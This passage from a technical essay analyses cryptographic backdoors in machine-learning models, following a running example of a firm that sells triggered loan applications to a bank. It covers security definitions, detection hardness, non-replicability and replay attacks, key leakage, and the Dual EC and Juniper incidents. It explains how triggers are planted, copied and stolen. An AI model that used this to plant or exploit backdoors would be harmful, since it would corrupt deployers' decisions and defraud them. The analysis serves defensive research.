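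$$\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{S}:\quad \Pr_{k,\ \text{coins of } S}\big[S(M_k)\in T_k\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The other fixes the key, and therefore the model, first:

$$\text{for nearly every } k \text{, and for every } S\in\mathcal{S}:\quad \Pr_{\text{coins of } S}\big[S(M_k)\in T_k\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The first probability is an average over all the keys the planter might have drawn, while the second is for a single key. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains all small circuits, a key holder is outside the class in the first version and inside it in the second.

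### Fix the sampler, then draw the key

Cryptographers normally fix an efficient adversary before the key generator runs. The definition of unforgeability that Goldwasser and colleagues use follows this order. Bogdanov and colleagues use the same order for their backdoor, even though their adversary may read every weight in the model.

The key holder has the key as an input, while the samplers in the class receive only the model. The key is the relevant difference because activation itself takes very little time. Activating the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues takes 10,000 additions for an input with 10,000 entries. An outsider may use any polynomial amount of time and still fail.

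The class does not contain the key holder just because one of its programs has Snoogle's actual key written into it. The guarantee averages that program's success over all possible keys. If the trigger is the random checksum with a 128-bit key, the program works only when Snoogle draws the key it contains, which has probability $2^{-128}$. The key holder does better by choosing the program after seeing the key.

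The bank can therefore draw conclusions only about people whose methods do not depend on the key, which excludes Snoogle, its customers and a thief who has copied the key. An honest applicant will almost certainly never submit a triggered application, and with the signature backdoor the same is true of a hired tester who reads the whole model. The bank must also assume that Snoogle drew the key at random. If Snoogle used a string of zeros, a tester who tried that string would succeed every time.

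Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use the same asymmetry to prove authorship of a model, by planting a secret vector and revealing it later. Anyone could check the proof with two queries, by comparing the model's outputs on the all-zero input and on the secret vector. The trainer always passes this check, and any efficient procedure without the secret passes with negligible probability. The simple version works only once because the check makes the vector public.

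### Fix the model, then allow every small circuit

The bank has one particular model, so it may prefer a guarantee about that model. Suppose an application is 10,000 bits long. For every application $x$, there is a circuit that ignores its input and outputs $x$. It needs at most one constant gate per output bit, or about 10,000 gates. The class of all circuits with up to a million gates therefore contains such a circuit for every possible application, including every triggered one, even if nobody knows which circuit it is.

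This changes what a guarantee about distributions means. Let $e(x)$ be any measure of the model's error on $x$. If the class contains all these printing circuits, then

$$\max_{S\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\leftarrow S}[e(x)]=\max_x e(x),$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest value, and the circuit that always prints the worst application attains it. A promise about "every efficiently samplable distribution" is then a promise about every input. In the earlier example, the predictor gave triggered applicants a 95% chance of repaying when only 10% of them would repay. The largest error is then at least 0.85, however small the trigger mass.

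If the bank could establish this version of the guarantee with any $\varepsilon$ below 1, it would not need to know who holds a key, because no triggered inputs would exist for a key holder to use. But every model with a working backdoor violates this version, although such a model can still satisfy the version that fixes the sampler first.

### Uniform and non-uniform procedures

The printing circuits are an example of non-uniform computation. A uniform procedure is a single program that has to work for every value of the security parameter $n$, while a non-uniform procedure may use a different circuit for each $n$. Equivalently, a non-uniform procedure is one program with an advice string that depends on $n$ and has at most polynomial length. The advice has to exist, but nobody needs to be able to compute it.

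Non-uniformity alone does not put the key holder in the class, because advice may depend on $n$ but not on a key that the planter draws later. If the sampler is fixed before the key is drawn, a circuit that prints one fixed application does no better than a program with one fixed key written into it.

Conversely, a guarantee that fixes the models first can still hold against uniform programs if the models form an infinite sequence with a fresh key for each $n$. Suppose a given program finds triggered inputs with negligible average probability $\varepsilon(n)$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches $c$ times its average with probability at most $1/c$, so the program's success probability reaches $n^2\varepsilon(n)$ at length $n$ with probability at most $1/n^2$. These probabilities sum to a finite value, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the program almost surely reaches that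 level at only finitely many lengths. There are only countably many programs, so almost surely this is true of all of them at once.

Considering only uniform procedures doesn't help a bank that has one model with $n=128$, because the distinction between uniform and non-uniform procedures disappears at a single key length. A uniform program can store a triggered input for that model and print it whenever $n$ is 128. The asymptotic definition still counts the program as a failure, because it can store such inputs for only finitely many key lengths.

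| Class of samplers | Fix the sampler, then draw the key | Fix the models, then allow every sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: one program for all key lengths | Holds if no efficient program can forge signatures | Can hold in the limit, but gives no bound for any single model |
| Non-uniform: a circuit for each key length | Holds if no small circuit can forge signatures | Fails if triggered inputs exist |

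### Collisions that nobody knows

Cryptographers met the same difficulty with hash functions, which reduce a message of any length to a fixed number of bits, $n$. People rely on collision resistance, which means that nobody can find two messages with the same hash. But there are more than $2^n$ messages of at most $n$ bits, so two of them must share a hash. As Rogaway pointed out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006), every such function therefore has an efficient collision finder, a short program that prints those two messages, although people might be unable to write it down.

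The traditional remedy is to define a family of hash functions and draw one at random after fixing the collision finder. The random index, or key, is public, and the definition needs it only to make this later draw random. Real hash functions such as SHA-1 have no such key. Rogaway considered treating SHA-1's fixed starting value as one, but objected that NIST, the American standards agency, never indicated that it had drawn this value at random, and that the value does not look random. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains the problem for SHA-512, where "collision resistant" means that no human being is known to have an algorithm that finds collisions.

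Rogaway solved this problem by changing the form of the theorems. A traditional theorem states that if an effective attack on a protocol exists, then so does an effective collision finder. For a hash function without a key, this is trivially true, because a collision finder exists whether or not there is an attack. Rogaway instead gives an explicit procedure for turning an attack into a collision.

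One of his examples is a signature scheme that hashes a message and then signs the hash. Given a forger $A$ for the whole scheme, he constructs a collision finder $C$ and a forger $B$ for the inner signature, both of which run $A$. If $A$'s forged message has the same hash as a message that $A$ has already had signed, $C$ outputs the two messages as a collision. Otherwise, $B$ outputs the new hash and its signature, which is a forgery against the inner scheme. Writing $\mathrm{Adv}$ for each procedure's probability of success, this gives

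$$\mathrm{Adv}(B)+\mathrm{Adv}(C)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Adv}(A).$$

Anyone who actually had a good $A$ would then actually have a good $B$ or a good $C$.

The proof for the signature backdoor can be read in the same way, since it turns any method of finding triggered applications into a method of forging signatures. On this reading, it applies to the single model on the bank's server, not to an average over keys. If the bank believes that no outsider can forge signatures under the verification key in that model, it can conclude that no outsider can use the trigger.

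Honestly trained networks can also contain bad inputs that nobody knows. For example, a network of the type that Bogdanov and colleagues study might take 10,000 numbers as input and have a random first layer that compresses them to 100 numbers. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ inputs whose entries are all 0 or 1, and each of the 100 numbers varies over a range about 8,000 wide. Dividing each range into $2^{99}$ equal parts makes $2^{9{,}900}$ cells. There are more inputs than cells, so at least two inputs fall into the same cell, and their first-layer outputs differ by at most about $10^{-26}$ in every coordinate. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient procedure can find a pair anywhere near that close. A guarantee that covered every small circuit would fail for this honest network, as it does for a tampered one.

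The comparison with hash functions fails for the planter, Snoogle. Cryptographers can reasonably disregard the program that prints a SHA-512 collision because, as far as anyone knows, nobody can write it. But Snoogle can easily write a program that prints a triggered application, and it sells the output. The bank can therefore rely on an argument from human ignorance only against people who don't know the key.

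### The cost of finding an attack

Some attacks rely on a large precomputed table, rather than printing a stored answer or searching from scratch. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) describes one against NIST P-256, a standard elliptic curve used for digital signatures. With the table, an attacker could recover a secret key from a public key in about $2^{86}$ steps, compared with about $2^{128}$ for the standard attack. The table depends on the curve and not on anyone's key, so this attack belongs to the non-uniform class even when the sampler comes first.

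Computing the table, however, would take about $2^{170}$ steps. Bernstein and Lange estimate that a 65-megawatt data centre could perform about $2^{87}$ bit operations a year, so it would need at least $2^{83}$ (about $10^{25}$) years. Even if the table were used against $2^{40}$ targets, computing it would take $2^{130}$ steps per target, more than the standard attack. The usual definitions include the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it. Under those definitions P-256 falls well short of its advertised security, although Bernstein and Lange stress that its users are in no danger. Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, argue that the non-uniform model is unnatural and undesirable for security proofs meant to guide practice.

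One remedy Bernstein and Lange recommend is to count an attack only if a small program could print it using limited computation. Both limits are necessary, because a large program could contain a copy of the attack, and a small program with unlimited computation could take $2^{170}$ steps to compute the table.

This rule excludes purely theoretical attackers, but it would not exclude Snoogle from a class defined after the model is fixed. A program that contains a 128-bit key and the instructions for using it is small and runs quickly. A size limit could exclude the key holder only if it were smaller than the key.

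### Limit the length of the sampler's description

For the random checksum, such a limit gives a guarantee that covers a class of samplers at once and requires no hardness assumption. The guarantee holds only if the samplers do not see the model, since anyone who reads it can copy the secret $n$-bit string $v$.

Describe each sampler by a string of bits that marks its own end, so that no description is the beginning of another. There are then at most $2^b$ samplers with descriptions of at most $b$ bits. Let $h_S(v)$ be the probability that sampler $S$ outputs an application that passes the checksum for $v$. The bound takes three steps:

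1. Any application chosen without knowledge of $v$ passes with probability $2^{-n}$, so the average of $h_S(v)$ over random $v$ is $2^{-n}$.
2. By Markov's inequality, the chance of drawing a $v$ for which $h_S(v)\ge\delta$ is at most $2^{-n}/\delta$.
3. The chance that this happens for at least one sampler is at most the sum of the chances for all of them, and there are at most $2^b$.

The result is

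$$\Pr_v\big[\text{some sampler of at most } b \text{ bits has } h_S(v)\ge\delta\big]\ \le\ \frac{2^{\,b-n}}{\delta}.$$

For $n=128$, $b=64$ and $\delta=2^{-32}$, the bound is $2^{64-128+32}=2^{-32}$, or about $2.3\times10^{-10}$. Except with that probability, every sampler on the list hits the trigger for Snoogle's key less than once in four billion attempts on average. The table shows how quickly the bound changes with the lengths.

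| Key length $n$ | Description length $b$ | Bound for $\delta=2^{-32}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 | $2^{-64}$ |
| 128 | 64 | $2^{-32}$ |
| 128 | 96 | 1, which excludes nothing |
| 256 | 96 | $2^{-128}$ |
| 256 | 192 | $2^{-32}$ |

The proof uses only the number of samplers on the list and the fact that the list was complete before Snoogle drew $v$. Sixty-four bits is only eight characters of text, but it could identify a sampler on the list with a gigabyte of code that runs for a century. The length $b$ therefore measures how much choice of sampler remained after the planter had drawn the key.

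The bound is nearly the best possible. A sampler that contains the first 64 bits of $v$ and guesses the other 64 at random succeeds with probability $2^{-64}$. Its description takes 64 bits plus a few for instructions, and for a 64-bit sampler the bound at $\delta=2^{-64}$ is exactly 1. When $b$ is slightly more than $n$, the description can contain the whole key, so the key holder is inside the class.

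An auditor can apply this result to the one model the bank has, because the probability covers all the samplers together. If the bank runs every test in a library that was complete before Snoogle drew its key, it should expect them all to miss the trigger. The bound is also useful if investigators find a program that hits the trigger once in a thousand runs. Except with probability about $2^{-32}$, no sampler with a description of 86 bits or less could do so well. The program's author must therefore have relied on much more than a lucky guess, and probably had the key or had read the model.

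Query access weakens the result. A sampler that submits $q$ applications before producing its output has made $q+1$ attempts, so the bound grows by a factor of $q+1$. With a million queries, the $2^{-32}$ in the main example becomes about $2^{-12}$, or one in 4,000.

For the signature backdoor, the samplers may read the model, but the guarantee then needs a limit on running time, because a very short program can take the verification key from the model and try every possible signature. Suppose that no program within some time limit finds triggered inputs with average probability above $2^{-88}$. The same three steps then cover all programs of up to 32 bits that respect the limit. The chance that any of them succeeds with probability $2^{-24}$ or more is at most $2^{32-88+24}=2^{-32}$.

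### How hard it is to check that no trigger exists

None of these limits on the sampler protects the bank from Snoogle itself. For that, the bank would have to show that its model has no triggered inputs. How hard this is to check depends on what counts as a triggered input.

If the bank has a trusted clean network, it can ask whether the two networks always give the same output. A single application on which they differ would disprove this, but there may be no short proof that they always agree. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places this question in the class co-NP, whose problems have short, easily checked proofs whenever the answer is no. For networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the question is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class.

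Without a clean network for comparison, the bank might look for a patch trigger. This is a fixed set of values that forces the same decision whatever the rest of the input contains, such as particular digits in certain fields that get any application approved. Let $I$ be the positions the patch covers, $G$ a finite set of allowed values, $A$ the set of permitted inputs and $j$ the forced decision. The question is whether

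$$\exists\,\tau\in G^I\ \ \forall\,x\in A:\quad \text{the network assigns class } j \text{ to } x \text{ with } \tau \text{ written over the positions } I .$$

In September 2026, Wurm proved that patch detection for ReLU networks is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies problems by how often "there exists" and "for every" alternate in them. An NP problem, on the first level, is to decide whether a solution exists, while a $\Sigma_2^P$ problem is to decide whether some choice succeeds against every possible response. Completeness means that patch detection is as hard as any problem in $\Sigma_2^P$.

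The proof encodes a logical formula in a network. Some of the formula's variables become the patch, and the others become the rest of the input. The network counts how many of the formula's clauses are true and assigns the target class whenever at least one is false. For example, a formula might have the clauses "$u$ or $v$" and "$u$ or not $v$", where $u$ is the patch. If $u$ is false, exactly one clause is true whatever $v$ is, so the network always assigns the target class, and "false" is a trigger. If $u$ is true, both clauses are true and the patch fails. In general, finding a trigger means finding patch values that make the formula unsatisfiable, which is a known $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem.

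To certify that a network has no patch trigger, an auditor must show that every patch fails on at least one input. Existing verification tools can check one patch at a time, although each check is a co-NP-complete problem. A three-by-three patch of black or white pixels requires at most 512 checks. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are $256^9=2^{72}$ possible patches, or about $5\times10^{21}$. Wurm shows that no method can decide in general whether a network has a patch trigger using polynomially many such checks, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. Even if an informant told the bank what the patch was, proving that it worked on every input could be hard, though trying it on a few thousand applications would give strong evidence.

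The result requires patch values to come from a finite set. If they can be any real numbers, the problem is still in $\Sigma_2^P$, but nobody knows whether it is complete. Wurm's construction fails in that case because a value of 1/2 makes both $u$ and "not $u$" count as false. A clean network can then appear to have a trigger that no permitted patch could produce. Wurm suggests this may be why detection methods that search over continuous values sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

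Wurm's theorem also concerns the hardest networks, and many real ones may be easy to check. It does not cover the signature backdoor, whose trigger differs for each application. The undetectability theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues apply instead to models that a planter would actually produce. If a training method has a white-box undetectable backdoor, an efficient certifier that examines only the finished model and never passes a backdoored one must also reject almost every honest model. Otherwise, it could be used to distinguish honest models from backdoored ones.

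## What does restricting who knows the key buy?

A bank that cannot prove that its model has no triggers may still be safe if nobody who knows the key sends it an application. Its safety then depends on who has the key, what they pass on, and what others can learn by watching them.

### Inputs chosen without the key

The best case for the bank is that whoever supplies the inputs knows nothing about the key. With the random checksum, the key is a string $v$ of $n$ random bits, and an input fixed in advance passes with probability $2^{-n}$. Adding up the chances for $q$ such inputs gives

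$$\Pr_v\big[\text{at least one of } x_1,\dots,x_q \text{ is triggered}\big]\ \le\ \frac{q}{2^n}.$$

Suppose a lender scores a billion applications a day. With a 128-bit key, the chance of even one accidental trigger is about $3\times10^{-30}$ per day and $10^{-25}$ per century. With a 64-bit key, it is about two in a million per century. With a 40-bit key, an accidental trigger would occur roughly every three years, and with a 32-bit key, every four or five days.

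The bound holds even if a hostile expert with an unlimited computer wrote all the applications, provided that Snoogle drew $v$ at random and the applications do not depend on $v$. The bank cannot confirm this independence by testing the model, because it depends on whether anyone passed information about $v$ to whoever wrote the applications.

Independence can also be partial. If an applicant learns $b$ bits of information about $v$, perhaps from a partly printed log file, the bound rises to $2^b q/2^n$, by the same counting argument as for samplers with $b$-bit descriptions. If the applicant learns 64 bits of a 128-bit key, a billion attempts still succeed with probability at most about $5\times10^{-11}$. If 100 bits leak, only about 270 million possible keys remain, and a billion attempts are enough to try them all.

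### Who holds what

Snoogle has a business reason to break independence because it earns money only when triggered applications reach the bank. The table shows what the bank can still rely on as more people gain access to the key, to triggered inputs or to the model.

| Situation | What it lets people do | What the bank can still count on |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planter has the key, and it has no influence on the inputs | Nothing | For the checksum, $q$ inputs include a triggered one with probability at most $q/2^n$ |
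| The planter sells signed inputs | Buyers can submit what they bought | Other people's inputs are triggered with negligible probability |
| An observer records signed inputs | The observer can resubmit exact copies | The observer cannot make new ones |
| An observer sees an input before and after the planter adds a secret vector | The observer can trigger any input | Nothing against this observer |
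| Someone reads a model that contains only a verification key | The reader can recognise triggered inputs | The reader cannot make any |
| Someone reads a model that contains a symmetric key | The reader can recognise triggered inputs and make them | People who can only query the model still cannot make any |

A planter who sells signed applications keeps control of sales, because the signature covers the customer's name, income and requested amount, and a customer who later wants a different loan has to buy again. The bank's losses then depend on how many applications Snoogle chooses to sell, and no theorem covers that number.

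The last two rows differ because a signature scheme uses one key to make signatures and another to check them. A message authentication code, its symmetric counterpart, uses the same secret key for both, so a model that checks these codes has to contain that key. The bank's engineers, the company that runs its servers and a thief with a copy of the weights would therefore all have the key, as they would with the checksum backdoor.

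If the model generates text instead of classifying applications, a symmetric key in its weights could in principle let one copy write text that triggers another, because the weights would contain everything needed to write a triggered input. This need not happen, since the checksum construction only compares inputs with the key and does not connect the key to the model's output. A model that contains only a verification key could not write such text, except with negligible probability, because it is an efficient procedure without the signing key and unforgeability applies to it as it does to any outsider.

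Keeping the key out of the model does not always protect it once the planter starts using it. In the simplest obfuscated backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, the model stores a scrambled version of a secret seed, and a triggered input contains the seed itself. Someone who reads the model cannot recover the seed, but anyone who sees a single triggered input can copy the seed into any other input.

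### Non-replicability

Goldwasser and colleagues define the missing property by comparing two attackers. The first, $A$, receives the backdoored model $\tilde h$ and may ask for triggered versions of as many inputs as it has time to request. The second, $B$, receives only $\tilde h$. Each must produce two inputs $u$ and $u'$ such that

$$\|u-u'\|\le\gamma\quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(u)\ne\tilde h(u').$$

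The triggered inputs that $A$ received do not count. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient $A$, there is an efficient $B$ with

$$\Pr[A \text{ succeeds}]-\Pr[B \text{ succeeds}]\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The published definition bars received inputs only from the second position in the pair. The two conditions treat $u$ and $u'$ alike, so an attacker could succeed without making anything new by putting a received input first and its original second. Barring received inputs from both positions fixes this, and the proof below uses the corrected definition.

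The definition compares two attackers because a clean model may already have pairs of similar inputs with opposite decisions, which an attacker may find without using the backdoor. Non-replicability requires only that triggered examples do not make such pairs easier to find.

The signature backdoor has this property if its signatures are strongly unforgeable. The proof turns any $A$ into a suitable $B$:

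1. First, $A$ almost never outputs a new signed input. If it did, the forger from the proof of unfindability could run $A$ and answer its requests with signatures from a signing service. A new signed input from $A$ would contain a message and signature that the service had never issued together.
2. $B$ receives $\tilde h$ and generates a signing key and a verification key of its own. It replaces the verification key in $\tilde h$ with the new one to obtain a model $\tilde h'$.
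3. $B$ runs $A$ on $\tilde h'$ and answers its requests with the new signing key. The new keys come from the same distribution as Snoogle's, so $A$ succeeds as often as it would against the real model.
4. $B$ outputs the pair that $A$ produces. By the first step, neither input has a valid signature under the new key. Neither has one under Snoogle's key, which $A$ never saw. Both models therefore treat the two inputs exactly as the clean model does, and a pair that succeeds against $\tilde h'$ also succeeds against $\tilde h$.

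The checksum backdoor, by contrast, is easy to replicate. Anyone who knows how it groups the entries can recover $v$ from a single triggered input by computing the parity of each group. Someone who does not know the groups can still make a new triggered input from three existing ones by multiplying their signs at each position. In every group, the new input's parity is the sum of three parities that all equal $v_i$, which is again $v_i$.

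### Replay

An observer can still resubmit a recorded input under non-replicability. The signature check keeps no record of past signatures, so it accepts the same one every time, and the definition explicitly does not count such copies as violations. A replayed loan application carries the original customer's name and amount, so it is useful mainly to that customer or to an impostor.

The bank can stop exact copies by keeping a list of past applications and refusing repeats. But in some signature schemes, anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid signature on the same message. An application altered this way would get past the bank's filter without anyone having signed a new message, which is another reason to care about strong unforgeability.

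Replay is far more dangerous if the signature covers only part of the input. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) adapted the signature backdoor to image classifiers. They hide a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels. The message is text chosen by the attacker plus the image's true label. When the signature is valid, the program swaps the top class's score with the score of another class, which depends on the label.

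Ngo and colleagues restate the non-replicability theorem for this kind of backdoor. But unless the attacker's text identifies the particular image, an observer can copy the hidden bits from one image into another. The second image then has a valid signature and triggers the backdoor, without any forgery. The original proof avoids this problem because the signed message is the whole input apart from the signature field, so any new input has a new message or a new signature.

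Ngo and colleagues also propose a legitimate use: a model's owner gives each authorised user a personal signature and prepares a separate set of test inputs for each user. The model does well on a user's test inputs only when that user's signature accompanies them. If an unauthorised person presents a working signature, the owner can identify who leaked it. This may discourage leaks, but a leaked signature keeps working until the owner changes the model.

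### When one example gives away the key

The random-feature backdoor of 2022 and the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues published in 2026 both add a fixed secret vector $k$ to every input they trigger. Anyone who sees one input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to recover $k$. Snoogle's first customer would therefore learn the whole key and could open a competing profile-cleaning service.

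The leak may matter less than it seems for the random-feature backdoor, because Bogdanov and colleagues report that outsiders can find equally close adversarial examples without the key. If so, $B$ succeeds about as often as $A$, and the backdoor might satisfy the comparative definition of non-replicability because nobody needs the key. With the 2026 backdoor, by contrast, an outsider cannot efficiently find even one pair of inputs with such similar outputs before seeing an example, but can produce a pair from any input after seeing one.

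An observer may not need the original inputs to find $k$. If the triggered inputs otherwise resemble ordinary ones, their average differs from the ordinary average by $k$. Suppose $k$ has 10,000 entries of $\pm1$ and each entry of an ordinary input varies with a standard deviation of 50. Averaging 62,500 triggered inputs reduces the standard error of each entry to 0.2, which gives about a 99.7% chance of getting every sign right. If the key were ten times larger, 625 inputs would be enough. The observer could then confirm the result with two queries to the model.

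Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer who uses the secret to prove authorship could do so with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the trainer knows a suitable vector but reveals nothing else about it. Someone who has seen many of these proofs still cannot produce a new one. General-purpose methods for such proofs are slow, but the researchers expect this case to be practical because the check only runs the model on two inputs. This does not help someone who wants to attack with the backdoor, because the model has to receive the triggered input itself.

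### Dual EC: a secret key in a public standard

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, shows how restricting knowledge of a key can work out in practice. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and NIST standardised it in 2006. Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys, and usually gets them by stretching a short random seed into a long stream of output.

The Dual EC generator uses two public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the multiplier from the result. Let $x(\cdot)$ be the first coordinate of a point and $s$ the generator's current internal state. The generator outputs $x(sQ)$ with two of its 32 bytes removed, and its next state is $x(sP)$.

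In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that someone who knows a number $d$ with $P=dQ$ can predict the generator. The calculation takes one line:

$$d\cdot(sQ)=s\cdot(dQ)=sP .$$

The attacker tries the $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible values of the missing bytes, reconstructs $sQ$, and multiplies by $d$ to get the next state, which determines all later output. Whoever chose the points $P$ and $Q$ could easily have generated $d$ along with them, but anyone else would have to break elliptic-curve cryptography to find it from $P$ and $Q$ alone. The NSA calls such an arrangement "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us".

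Press reports in September 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had designed the weakness deliberately. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. Juniper Networks, which used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, told customers they were safe because it had generated its own points and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* recounts that both assurances were wrong. A programming error kept the second generator from running, so the firewalls had been exposing raw Dual EC output since 2008. By August 2012, an intruder had also replaced Juniper's $Q$ with another point. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) identifies this change as the source of the flaw that let outsiders decrypt traffic. To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers bought a Juniper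 device, installed a $Q$ for which they knew $d$, and decrypted three kinds of test connection from recorded traffic.

Juniper discovered the intrusion only in December 2015. It first restored its earlier $Q$, and agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings. Paterson (2017) wrote that Juniper, and possibly others, could read customers' traffic but then "lost the capability to persons unknown". Juniper may never have had that capability, though. The company never explained how it had generated its $Q$, and nobody outside knows whether anyone ever had the matching $d$.

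The intruder took over the backdoor without stealing a key, by changing one constant and the expected answer in a self-test. The altered firewalls' output appears to have been indistinguishable from that of earlier versions, so testing it would not have revealed the change. Adding a comparable weakness to software that had none would have required much larger changes.

Snoogle's model carries the same risk. Someone with write access to the bank's server could replace the verification key in the weights with their own. Snoogle's customers' applications would stop working, and the intruder could sell new ones. The model's decisions on ordinary applications would stay the same. The bank could detect the replacement by comparing a fingerprint of the weights with one taken on delivery, but this would not reveal the original backdoor.

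### What post-processing can repair

Users who cannot replace a suspect generator might try to clean its output. In *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (2015), Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues worked out when this is possible. In their definition, a backdoored generator's output looks random to every efficient observer who knows only the public parameters, but someone with the secret key can recognise or predict it. Dual EC does not quite meet this definition, because an outsider can distinguish its output from random bits with an advantage of about 0.01 after roughly $2^{16}$ steps.

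Better versions of the backdoored generator exist exactly when there is public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look random. Given such encryption, a generator can encrypt a fresh secret at each step, output the encrypted message and use the secret as its next state. Only the key holder can decrypt the output and learn that state. Conversely, a backdoored generator can be used to encrypt single bits. The sender transmits the generator's output for a 1 and truly random bits for a 0, and only the key holder can tell them apart. A backdoored generator therefore requires a stronger assumption than a signature trigger does, since signatures need only one-way functions.

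Dodis and colleagues show that applying a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, to the generator's outputs does not repair the generator if the saboteur knows the function in advance. The generator can encrypt the seed for its later output and leak the encrypted seed one bit at a time. For each output, it draws candidates until the first bit of the hashed candidate equals the next bit to be leaked, which takes about two tries on average. If the encrypted seed is 2,000 bits long, the key holder can predict every output after the first 2,000. The first bits look random to everyone else because encrypted messages look random.

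The repair works if the user adds a salt to each output before hashing it. The salt is a random string that the user draws after the saboteur has built the generator, and the repair still works if the key holder learns it afterwards. The proof treats the hash function as a truly random function, so the key holder can recognise a hashed output only by guessing the raw output behind it. If the key made raw outputs easy to guess, the generator would often give the same output from two independent seeds, and an outsider could notice this by running the generator on their own seed and comparing outputs. The assumption that the generator looks random to outsiders rules this out.

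For $q$ outputs of $n$ bits each and a salt of $k$ bits, the key holder's advantage is at most

$$\delta+\frac{q^2}{2^n}+\frac{q_G}{2^k}+q\,q_A\sqrt{\delta+\frac1{2^n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest advantage an outsider has against the original generator, and $q_G$ and $q_A$ are the numbers of hash computations by the generator and the key holder. With $n=256$, $k=128$, $q=2^{20}$, $q_G=q_A=2^{40}$ and $\delta=2^{-160}$, the bound is about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. Because of the square root, the theorem demands a lot from the original generator. If $\delta$ were $2^{-100}$, the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

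The salt works because the user chooses it late, even if it does not stay secret. But the scrambling must also be irreversible. A keyed scrambling that the key holder can undo after learning the salt protects the user only if the salt stays secret forever. *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (Ball, Dodis and Goldin, 2023) studies another approach, combining the outputs of several suspect generators, because no fixed function applied to a single generator's output can repair every generator.

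### Keys that age

A key that nobody else can compute today may become computable later. For example, an RSA verification key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can sign. Researchers measure how hard the primes are to find by factoring published challenge numbers.

In 2020, an international team factored an 829-bit number using 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that this took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth some \$414,000, and that the main computation ran for about two weeks. Lu used a known algorithm, but AI coding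 agents helped him move existing software to graphics processors and tune it, which made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper.

Steve Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, broke the new record before the month ended. He factored an 896-bit number with help from the company's model Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors, as Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026) reports.

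Suppose Snoogle had delivered a model with an 862-bit RSA verification key in 2021. No one had publicly factored a number of that size, so Snoogle might have expected to remain the only holder of the signing key. By September 2026, anyone with a copy of the weights and \$414,000 could have computed that key, and ten fraudulent loans of \$50,000 would have covered the cost. The bank could not have replaced the key in time, because it didn't know the key was there. Even deleting the model would not have protected the bank if it later bought the same model from Snoogle again and an attacker had kept an old copy.

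These methods are still far from breaking 2,048-bit keys, the usual minimum today. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit key is about as hard to break as a 74-bit symmetric key. A 2,048-bit key is comparable to a 112-bit symmetric key, so breaking it would take about $2^{38}$, or 270 billion, times as much work.

Another attack from 2026 is directly relevant to non-replicability because it forges RSA signatures without factoring. The attacker sends a great many numbers to a service that applies the secret key to whatever it receives. After a long computation, the attacker can sign any message without the service. For a 1,024-bit key, this takes about $2^{65}$ operations instead of the $2^{80}$ needed for factoring, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The researchers carried it out in a few months on a university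 cluster, using about 1,380 core-years. For a 2,048-bit key, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives a reduction from $2^{112}$ to $2^{90}$.

Snoogle's profile-cleaning business would be such a service if it used "textbook" RSA, which signs numbers without first padding them in a prescribed format. The non-replicability theorem does not apply to textbook RSA because the scheme is not unforgeable in the required sense: multiplying two signatures gives a valid signature on the product of the messages. The researchers consider their attack impractical against the common padded forms of RSA.

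The two additive backdoors rely instead on lattice problems, which also came under new scrutiny in November 2026. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices much faster, as the numbers grow, than cryptographers had thought possible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its results strengthen the case for relying on them. Both additive backdoors use unstructured lattices, so the discovery does not endanger their keys.

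A planter who signed triggers with ML-DSA, a NIST standard based on structured lattices, would have slightly more reason to worry. At current key sizes, the new attack needs far more computation than older ones. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would require a quantum computer with at least $2^{1000}$ quantum bits. But CIRG expects improvements soon, and does not know whether they will make practical systems easier to break.

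As long as outsiders can only query the model, the checksum bound does not weaken over time in this way, because it depends on the number of attempts, not the amount of computation.

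## Does it help if the planter cannot choose the trigger or write to the weights?

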